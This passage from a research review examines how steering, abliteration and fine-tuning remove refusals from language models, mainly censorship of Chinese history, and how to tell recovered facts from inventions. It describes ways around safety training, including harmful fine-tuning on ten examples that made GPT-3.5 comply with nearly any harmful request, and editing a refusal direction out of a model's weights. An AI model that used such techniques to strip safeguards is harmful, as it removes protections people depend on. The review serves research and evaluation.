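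The events of June 1989 have many names, including "June Fourth" and several euphemisms. A model that fails a question using one name may answer it correctly with another, so a test that uses a single name can underestimate how much can be recovered from the model. This could matter more for an obscure event, which may have one name in local sources and another in the few English ones.

Facts about frequently mentioned subjects also seem harder to override. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact, for instance by associating Poland with London. The models were more likely to give the memorised answer anyway when the subject was more frequently mentioned. A question that repeats an official falsehood should therefore mislead a model less when the event is well documented, though the study did not test political history.

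### Frequent relations are more linear

Coverage also seems to affect how a model represents facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. They dropped one from the analysis because Antarctica was the answer to 74% of its questions.

Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. Let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ the final activation, from which the model produces "trumpet". A transformer's computation from $s$ to $o$ is complicated, but for some relations a linear approximation works well:

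$$o\approx Ws+b.$$

The same matrix $W$ and vector $b$, estimated from eight examples, must work for every musician. To test this, the researchers used the approximation to edit the activation for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar", then checked whether it did. They call the share of successful edits causality. A relation that scores above 0.9 counts as almost perfectly linear.

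They then counted how often each subject appeared together with its answer in the training data. They could do this because the corpora are public for all three models they studied, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI and the older GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens and tested eight versions saved at different stages of training.

Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held whether a relation reached them early or late in training. Smaller models may need more exposure, but three models are too few to establish this.

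A model can also know facts that it does not represent linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claims, because testing them would require pretraining models again on altered data.

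The study measured factual relations, not refusal directions, so it does not show that refusals about frequent subjects are easier to remove. It might still be relevant to whether the answer survives steering. If steering adds a vector $v$ to the subject's activation, a linear relation gives

$$W(s+v)+b=(Ws+b)+Wv.$$

In a linear relation, the shift $Wv$ is the same for every subject, so if it is small, steering leaves all the answers nearly unchanged. In a nonlinear relation, the shift depends on the subject, so the same vector could preserve one answer and corrupt another. Linearity would therefore make the effect of steering on frequent facts more uniform, but not necessarily smaller, because a large $Wv$ would disturb all the answers. This is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested on censored history.

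*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) connects linearity with steering. Across 24 families of concepts, steering with a difference in means worked when the model encoded the concept linearly in a form that directly affected its output, and failed when the encoding was nonlinear. Merullo and colleagues studied the link between a subject and its answer, whereas steering requires the concept that the vector represents to be linear. For removing refusals, that concept is refusal itself, which fine-tuning largely creates. The two studies together therefore do not show that frequent subjects are easier to steer.

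### More varied questions, steadier directions

Researchers can also ask about more aspects of a well-documented event, such as who gave the orders, where soldiers fired and how foreign newspapers reported it. For an obscure event, they may have only a few versions of one question, and a model that does not recognise the event may not refuse any of them.

The number of prompts needed depends on how well the individual differences in activation agree. Suppose the true average difference has length 1, and the difference for each pair of prompts deviates from it in a random direction by a typical distance $\sigma$ (here a number, not the function above). In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity between the average of $n$ differences and the true direction is about

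$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, 16 pairs give a similarity of 0.97. With $\sigma=3$, the same number gives 0.80, and reaching 0.97 takes 144 pairs.

Experiments support the general idea. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets and found that it worked better when the individual differences in a dataset pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the vectors for such datasets also stopped changing after fewer samples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several model families, steering works better when the two groups of activations are more clearly separated.

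None of these studies measured corpus coverage, so whether well-documented subjects give better agreement is an open question. More varied questions could even increase the scatter. A few nearly identical questions would agree closely, but their average might mostly reflect their shared wording. The contrast set matters less when researchers derive one vector from many subjects, as they usually do, because each subject contributes little. It should matter most for a vector derived from a single event, such as the one Frank derived from questions about Tiananmen.

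### Answers that are easier to confirm

Part of the apparent advantage could arise because correct answers about well-documented history are easier to confirm. Suppose a steered model answers 60% of questions correctly about both a famous event and an obscure one. A checker with good sources confirms 95% of the correct answers about the famous event, but can confirm only half of those about the obscure one. The reported accuracy is then 57% for the famous event and 30% for the obscure one.

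The automated checker in Smith and colleagues' study made errors of this kind. It never accepted a reference that human raters judged fabricated, but it missed 17 of the 153 ratings in which a person judged the reference real. The references in all 17 cases had some defect, such as a wrong year or journal, so obscurity was not the only problem. In the citation analysis, about 10% of the candidate papers had no confident match in the OpenAlex index, and these were disproportionately obscure.

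Researchers may also be more likely to notice and publish successes on well-known events. Tiananmen is the standard example in work on Chinese models, partly because most readers can recognise a correct answer about it. A correct answer about a strike in a provincial town would not stand out, and without local records nobody could tell it from an invented one. A checker who accepts plausible answers would instead overstate success on obscure subjects.

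### Well-documented subjects may be the most censored

So far the two subjects in the example had the same refusal rate after steering, but in practice developers may train a model hardest to avoid the best-known events. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. To comply, a company would probably start with the subjects its users and regulators are most likely to ask about, and it could easily produce many training examples for them. This is a guess, because developers do not publish how many examples they use for each subject.

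Stronger refusal training could reduce the advantage of good coverage. On the obscure subject, the steered model answered 19% of questions correctly. It knows 90% of the answers on the documented subject, so its score there would fall to 19% only if it still refused about 79% of questions after steering (0.21 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19). Refusals would have to be very resistant to steering for that to happen, so good coverage can make up for a good deal of extra censorship.

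Training can also lower the share of correct answers without causing refusals, by teaching the model to give an approved account. Steering can damage answers even without such training. After Frank removed Qwen3-8B's political direction, the model brought up Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, one of the best-documented events in modern Chinese history. An obscure event may avoid both problems if the developer never thought to censor it and the model answers without steering.

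### Whose account the corpus contains

For censored history, the relevant count is probably how often an event appears together with the censored fact. Counting mentions of the event alone can be misleading, because many of the documents may omit the fact or deny it. For example, Chinese web pages can mention Tiananmen Square thousands of times in connection with parades, flag ceremonies and tourism. Merullo and colleagues found that co-occurrence of subject and answer predicted linearity better than the frequency of either alone.

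*State media control influences large language models* measured how much Chinese state media text appears in CulturaX, a public training corpus. Waight and colleagues searched its Chinese documents for long sequences of words shared with newspaper articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved news. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing official websites from a corpus would leave most of this text in place.

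Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. After 64,000, it answered that China is not an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web documents still answered that it is. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. A steered model could therefore answer the same question differently in Chinese and English even if steering removed all refusals in both. In Chinese, a drop in refusals might just produce more answers that repeat the government's account.

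State media's share of web text varies widely between languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from the websites of state-owned, state-funded or state-managed media in FineWeb, a set of public web corpora. Their share was 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, but only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, two languages with far more other text. The Chinese figure is much lower than 1.64% partly because Li and colleagues counted by website, which left out copies on other sites, and partly because the corpora differ.

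A high share does not necessarily favour the government that censors a subject. Li and colleagues include public broadcasters with independent newsrooms, and their list of state-controlled outlets contains Radio Free Asia, which the United States funds. Their totals for each language combine outlets from different countries, so the Uyghur figure does not show how much of the text follows Beijing's position. It does suggest that what a model knows about Uyghur history when asked in Uyghur may depend on a few outlets.

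Censorship laws affect the rest of the web too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, notes that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights. Russian-language text on those subjects therefore tends to give the state's view, even on private websites. The model's developers filtered their Russian data for this reason. More coverage of a restricted subject in a language affected by such laws could strengthen the official account without making the suppressed fact easier to recover.

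### How to test the explanation directly

No published study seems to measure whether steering recovers more answers about subjects that the training corpus covers better. Existing work covers parts of the question. Separating the possible causes would require matching subjects on refusal rate and varying how often they appear in a known corpus.

One could start with a model whose corpus is open to search, such as OLMo, and a few hundred historical events. For each event, researchers would count how often it appears with its central facts, by language and source. They would write the questions and an answer key in advance, using several names for each event, and record the share $k$ that the model answers correctly. They would then train the model to refuse questions about all the events equally often, derive a single vector from a separate set of events, and apply it to the rest. The useful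 measure is the recovery rate,

$$\frac{\text{share correct after steering}}{\text{share correct before refusal training}},$$

which is 0.95 for both subjects in the opening example.

If coverage matters only because models learn frequent facts better, the recovery rate should be about the same for rare and frequent events. If steering damages rare facts more, perhaps because the model represents them less linearly, their recovery rate should be lower even where refusals fall equally. Poor contrast sets should have a clear effect if researchers derive a separate vector for each event, but little effect if all events share one. How easily people can verify answers should largely stop mattering, because the answer key exists before anyone sees the model's responses.

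Famous events differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so this design would still leave the cause uncertain. Researchers could isolate the effect of frequency by pretraining a small model on each of two versions of a corpus. In one version, event A would appear in 1,000 passages and event B in 10, and in the other the numbers would be reversed. If A were easier to recover in the first model and B in the second, frequency would be the likely cause. The experiment need not be very large. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) used several models pretrained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia to measure how recall varies with how often a model has seen a fact.

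The test would be harder to run on the Chinese models that prompted the question, because their developers have not released the pretraining corpora. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from a model's internal representations instead. They fitted their method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates of how often an answer appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. This test would need estimates of how often subjects and answers appear together, and for those the method was barely better than guessing. Its estimates for single terms could also be erratic. It estimated that Princess Diana appeared 5,826 times when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 times when it was about Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094.

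## How can one tell a recovered fact from a fluent invention?

A model that no longer refuses a question may state the fact, change the subject or make something up. All three responses lower the refusal rate, so a lower rate does not show that steering recovered any knowledge. The most dependable check is to compare the response with facts verified beforehand, though this misses some inventions.

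### Fewer refusals can mean more falsehoods

In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models after abliteration, the popular name for permanently removing a refusal direction by editing the weights. They used existing public abliterated versions, whose refusal direction came from harmful and harmless prompts, and asked them about subjects that Chinese models censor. The table gives percentages before and after abliteration.

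| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6.4 → 0.8 | 17.6 → 0.6 |
| Responses with a falsehood | 36.6 → 23.4 | 45.4 → 57.8 |
| Verified facts mentioned | 44.9 → 61.2 | 14.1 → 24.5 |

Abliteration nearly eliminated refusals in both models, but afterward the larger model stated falsehoods less often and the smaller one more often. If we measured only refusals, abliteration would seem to have helped the smaller model more.

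For example, suppose a model refuses a question in 60% of attempts, gives a false official account in 30% and answers correctly in 10%. If steering stops the refusals but leaves the other two responses in the same proportion, the false account rises to 75% of attempts and the correct answer to 25%. Both responses also became more frequent in the smaller Qwen3 model.

Counting only falsehoods can mislead too. One prompting method cut the smaller model's refusals to 0.2% and its responses with falsehoods to 14.9%. But the share of verified facts the model mentioned also fell, from 14.1% to 8.6%, because its responses were very short and rarely contained any information.

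### What each measure can distinguish

Phrase matching can detect open refusals but can't tell the other three outcomes apart, and it can mistake an answer for a refusal. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase anywhere, so they would count a full account of a massacre as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry".

A harmfulness classifier labels responses as safe or unsafe, so it can't distinguish between the four outcomes for questions about history. It would label a true account of June 1989, a refusal, a description of lanterns and a denial all as safe.

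A judge model can be instructed to recognise evasive responses. The judge in *Refusal Steering* counts deflections and propaganda as refusals, but it would accept a neutral sentence with an invented date as an answer. *Refusal Steering* acknowledges that it measured refusals and not whether answers were correct, so the fall in political refusals doesn't show how many of the new answers were true.

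Casademunt and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate each response's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100. The rating separates good answers from bad ones, but a response with almost no information and one that is entirely false both score below 25. The rating also depends on Gemini's knowledge of the subject.

Their other measure uses a list of verified facts for each question. Gemini first checks whether the response is a complete refusal. If not, it records whether the response mentions, omits or contradicts each fact. A correct answer mentions the main facts and contradicts none, a deflection mentions few or none, and a false statement contradicts at least one. This distinguishes all four outcomes, but it detects an invention only if the invention contradicts a listed fact. A made-up name for an army commander would go unnoticed if the list didn't include the real name.

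### How the March 2026 study established the facts

Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions that GPT-5.2 had written on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers and used 90 of them for the final test.

The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects and answered each question 20 times. Another model split the answers into single claims. A claim counted as a fact if it appeared at least three times and Gemini judged it correct. This gave over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

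A fact counts as "verified" if models from OpenAI and Google agreed on it. The list would therefore include any error common to both. It would also miss facts that GPT-4.1-mini rarely outputs, which makes the method weaker for obscure events. Some entries are closer to judgements, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion.

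Without any intervention, 36.6% of Qwen3-32B's responses and 45.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's contradicted at least one fact. The rate was 3.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, measured against facts from its own answers. Three much larger Chinese models had rates similar to Qwen3's: 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 43.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 43.8% for Qwen3.5-397B. These figures probably overstate how often the models state falsehoods on such subjects, because the researchers chose the questions with the worst answers. They scored a refusal 50 and a false answer close to 0, so the selection favoured questions that produce falsehoods over those that produce refusals.

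The study then tested changes to the prompts, the activations and the weights. Most made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated falsehoods. For DeepSeek-R1, the best method reduced the share of responses containing falsehoods to 5.6%. None of the methods used material on the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from the models themselves.

Casademunt and colleagues also pooled the ten responses to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the responses mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. By this count, the smaller Qwen3 model produced 26.5% of the facts before any change, 42.5% after abliteration and 73.2% after fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Abliteration ended almost all of the model's refusals, but its responses still omitted many facts that it had evidently learned.

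### Can a model recognise its own falsehoods?

If a model can recognise its own false answer as false, it probably did not give that answer out of ignorance. Casademunt and colleagues tested this only on responses that were clearly truthful or clearly untruthful by their measures. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of truthful and untruthful responses classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

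| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini classifies the response | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| The model classifies it as if another model had written it | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| A linear classifier reads the model's activations | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| The model says whether its own last response was inaccurate | 75.3 | 34.4 |

The form of the question made a large difference. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 95.5% of its untruthful responses when they were presented as another model's work, but only 20.5% when it was asked about its own last response. With the second form, it also flagged 51.6% of its truthful responses, so it did worse than guessing.

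These results are good evidence that the models can often identify a censored answer as wrong, but they may sometimes do so from tone alone. One Qwen3 answer praised the government's care for Uyghur cemeteries and dismissed reports of their destruction as one-sided. A model could classify this as propaganda without any information about the cemeteries. An invented date in a neutral sentence has no such clue, so self-classification is probably better at catching official falsehoods than fluent inventions.

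Another approach is to look for the true answer inside the model. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva-7B, an Italian model, prompts containing falsehoods. They examined 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood even though the correct word ranked highly in its intermediate layers. Ablating the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Ablating a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, restored it in none, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the corrections.

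They also trained a linear classifier that recognised true statements with 77% accuracy, but ablating its direction restored no correct answers. The experiment was small, and a falsehood in a prompt may work differently from one that a developer trained into the model.

The wording of the test question also strongly affected Davide and Collovà's results. Minerva accepted a falsehood for 18 of 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else, but for between one and four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. A question that presupposes an official account could therefore make a model seem ignorant of facts it would give if asked directly.

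### Fluent, confident and consistent answers

Removing refusals can make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on 21,600 forecasts of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, so any difference was a side effect. The abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

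Each model also had to write a sentence against its own forecast. In these sentences, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen. Qwen's numerical confidence rose, but Gemma's fell slightly, so a model's wording can become less uncertain while its numerical confidence falls.

Consistency is not a reliable sign of knowledge either. When the models repeated a forecast, they gave the same direction 91 to 95% of the time, although their forecasts were no better than chance. A model could also repeat an official falsehood about 1989 as consistently as a true account.

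Fafuła's study is a draft by one independent researcher, who finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the experiment had begun. The evidence for an increase in optimism is stronger, because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance. Fafuła also had to discard the first results and rerun the test, because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions.

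A study of history could include events that never happened as a simple control. If a steered model describes an invented massacre as fluently as a real one, its fluency is not evidence that its account of the real one comes from training data.

### Side effects on ability and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues tested models on general benchmarks before and after removing the refusal direction. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by at most 1.5 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five scores fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Most of these drops were within the margin of error, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have fallen only about 3% of the time.

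Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse. Some of the drop in score may therefore occur because the model is less cautious about false claims, not because it has lost knowledge. Either change could be equally bad for someone asking about disputed history.

Later studies found larger losses. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), abliteration lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points and changed scores on three other benchmarks by at most one point. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that TruthfulQA scores fell further with heavier ablation, by up to 21.8%. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, showed no significant loss at any level, so a good mathematics score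 does not show that a model is still truthful.

The military study also describes an abliterated model whose output probabilities had changed little on the prompts used to calibrate the method. Its average score on general tasks still fell by 12.3%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, fell by 27.8%.

Removing refusals can have the useful side effect of reducing omissions. In the study of criminal courts, the original model toned down or left out unpleasant details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. A manual check confirmed that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence, while the altered model kept them.

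### Uneven effects across prompts

An average improvement can hide questions on which steering makes the answer worse. Two studies measured how much steering favoured a desired answer over its alternative. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29 to 43% of all samples shifted in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the share ranged from 3 to 50%, depending on the dataset. If six questions shift by 3 in the right direction and four by 1 in the wrong one, the average is still a gain of 1.4. A study of censored history should report both the average change and how many answers became worse.

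*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* examined why steering fails on particular prompts. In 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the type of concept, the activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper's interpretation is that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 35% of failures, the activations looked the same as in successful cases, and the correct token ranked second to fifth. Researchers should therefore check the correct answer's probability before concluding that the model does not know it.

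### When steering goes too far

Stronger steering can make a model incoherent because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Suppose the information about a question has length 10, and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. The total length is $\sqrt{10^2+30^2}\approx 31.6$, so rescaling shrinks the original information to about a third of its former size. Casademunt and colleagues found that outputs became significantly worse above a certain strength.

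Steering can damage a model without reducing its refusals. In one of the stronger configurations in *Refusal Steering*, the 80-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 96.7 to 90.9, and the model still refused 67% of the political prompts.

Too much steering can also replace a refusal with a different trained response. Suppose a model assigns scores of 3 to a refusal, 2 to the fact and 1 to a false official account, and chooses each with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Each unit of steering lowers the refusal's score by 3 and raises the fact's by 1 and the official account's by 2. The table gives the resulting percentages.

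| Units of steering | Refusal | Fact | Official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 0 | 27 | 73 |

The first unit of steering strength makes the fact twice as likely. The second removes the last refusals but makes the official account the most likely response. Someone who chose the strength by counting refusals would choose two units, although one unit gives more correct answers.

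### One question under each measure

Casademunt and colleagues' test includes a question about what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in late 2008. Three of the facts on their list are that the authorities detained him for drafting and promoting Charter 08, that the charter called for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it. The table shows how each measure would probably score five invented responses. The last response adds a made-up detail that none of the measures would detect, because no fact on the list contradicts it.

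| Response | Phrase matching | Harmfulness classifier | Judge of refusals | Verified facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss this." | Refusal | Safe | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Liu Xiaobo was a literary critic who taught in Beijing." | Not a refusal | Safe | Refusal | 0 mentioned, 0 contradicted |
| "Police detained him for tax evasion." | Not a refusal | Safe | Not a refusal | 0 mentioned, 1 contradicted |
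| "Police detained him for drafting and promoting Charter 08, a call for democratic freedoms inspired by Charter 77." | Not a refusal | Safe | Not a refusal | 3 mentioned, 0 contradicted |
| The same answer, plus "They found the draft in a red suitcase." | Not a refusal | Safe | Not a refusal | 3 mentioned, 0 contradicted |

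## How does steering differ from undoing safety training by fine-tuning?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, and the refusals return once someone switches it off. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist, and it can also teach the model new facts, which a steering vector cannot do. So when a fine-tuned model answers correctly about a censored event, the answer may come from the new training data rather than the original model.

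### What it means to undo a refusal

Consider one step inside a layer, in which a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Steering by addition leaves $W$ alone and adds a vector $v$ to the result, while fine-tuning changes the matrix by some amount $\Delta W$:

$$\text{steering: } Wx+v,\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } (W+\Delta W)x=Wx+\Delta W\,x.$$

Steering adds the same vector $v$ for every prompt, while the change from fine-tuning, $\Delta W\,x$, depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning could therefore in principle make a model answer questions about 1989 without affecting its response to a request for help with fraud, and it would need no separate condition for when to intervene. The change from directional ablation also depends on the prompt, but ablation can only change the component along one direction.

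Neither steering nor fine-tuning necessarily erases what a model learned in safety training. A steered model's weights still contain everything that produced the refusals. Fine-tuning weakens the learned refusals, but some can survive and reappear under other conditions.

Anyone with a model's weights can also permanently remove a refusal direction from them, as in abliteration. The same kind of edit can restore one. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights of models that lost some of their refusals when developers fine-tuned them for a specialized field.

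### How little further training it takes

Fine-tuning does not require open weights. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through an online service without giving them the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used this service to train the model on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). Training on at most 100 examples also largely removed Llama 2's refusals, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists five other studies of such attacks from 2023, including one by Yang and others and one by Lermen and others.

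Fine-tuning also weakens refusals in newer models. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability that a response would open with a refusal phrase from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares open-weight models under many kinds of tampering, found signs that a base model and its assistant version differ in how well they resist it. The difference ran in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so it is hard to predict a model's resistance from the kind of training it has had.

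Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the effect varies with the model and the data. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models to summarise dialogues. Llama 2 then gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful instructions, up from 1.5%, while Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on school mathematics barely affected either model.

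*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on training Llama-3.1-8B on several harmless datasets. Before training, the model would have refused between 6% and 88% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. The higher this share, the more harmful its answers to other requests became after training. Training on the original dataset, before any rewording, barely changed the harmfulness score (1.01 before and 1.00 after). Harmless training data therefore seems to make a model's answers more harmful when it trains against an existing tendency to refuse.

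### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that just six steps of fine-tuning can cause such a large change because safety training mainly affects the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment. For example, Llama 2 began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They compared each chat model with its base model on harmful answers that another model had written. At each position $k$ in an answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, given the answer so far. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over all possible tokens $v$:

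$$D_k=\sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

Suppose the first token can only begin a refusal or begin an answer. If the chat model gives these two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.34. If the chat model's probabilities further into the answer are 0.25 and 0.75 and the base model's are still 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is only 0.007. The real models also diverged much more at the first few tokens than later.

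A second experiment supplied the opening of the response to test how much it matters. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to between 2% and 16% of the instructions when the response began with a refusal phrase, compared with 69% otherwise. The chat model could depend just as much on its opening. When its response started with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57%.

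The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.9 in a base model, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Safety training could lower the first to 0.05 without changing the second, which would reduce the whole answer's probability to 0.045. Anything that then raised the opening's probability back to 0.8 would return the whole answer's probability to 0.72.

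Qi and colleagues suggest why training would stop there. People who write example responses do not normally begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so training rarely penalises one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument. Under its assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on the early positions if the base model strongly tends to continue harmful text with more harmful text.

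The account fits fine-tuning well. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. When they repeated the full training but strongly limited how much the probabilities of the first five tokens could change, the share ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is better evidence than the pattern of changes, because it shows that protecting the first few tokens is enough to preserve most refusals.

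Safety training does have some effect later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average over three models was 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for one that presented the training data in stages. The depth of alignment therefore depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Does the same account explain steering?

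This partly explains why steering removes refusals. Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal direction from activations at the template markers, just before the response begins. Removing the direction there should make "I cannot" less likely. If safety training left the rest of the answer as probable as before, the model will then produce it, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.9.

However, Qi and colleagues did not test steering, and ablation normally applies to every token, so its success cannot show that the first tokens matter most. To test this, one could steer a model only while it produces the first five tokens. If shallow alignment were the whole explanation, the model should continue as if the steering were still on. Yang, Meier and colleagues ran a similar test on a reasoning model. The chain of thought written under steering preserved about half of the effect after steering stopped.

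Much of the process that leads to refusal also happens before the first token of the response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models already represent harm at the end of the instruction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at later points in a response, and the activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response grew longer. A model can evidently continue a harmful answer while its activations still represent the answer as harmful, so only the influence of this representation on the output is shallow.

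Fine-tuning changes more than the opening. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, it turned the models' harmfulness directions by 54.4 degrees on average. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts and distorts the internal representations involved in refusal. A steering vector computed before fine-tuning may therefore work poorly on the fine-tuned model. If the refusal direction also turned by 54.4 degrees, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions would be 0.58, and ablating the old one would leave about 66% of the component along the new one.

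The account explains political censorship less well. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* studied a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals in a test set. The difference between a refusal and an answer thus appears at the start of the output. In one example, the model refused to describe the 1989 protests but did so when the researchers supplied the beginning of its reasoning, as the account predicts. But when they made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore not enough to cause the political refusals, and the subject of the question must also have an effect.

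Deflections and official falsehoods fit the account even less well. The response about New Year lanterns, for example, avoids the protests in every sentence. Training a model on complete approved answers gives it a training signal throughout the response, not only at the opening. Such training could go deeper than training to refuse, but measuring this would require comparing base and chat models on political answers.

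Shallow alignment is a good explanation of why small changes to a model's weights or activations can remove refusals of harmful requests. It does not explain why one direction is often enough, since safety training could have made the same change to the first tokens through many directions.

### R1 1776, a fine-tuned alternative to political steering

In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to remove Chinese political censorship. The weights are free to download. According to the company's description of the data, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and a classifier then found 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. The prompts came from users who had allowed Perplexity to train on them. According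 to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the release, the company paired each prompt with a factual answer that included reasoning in R1's style.

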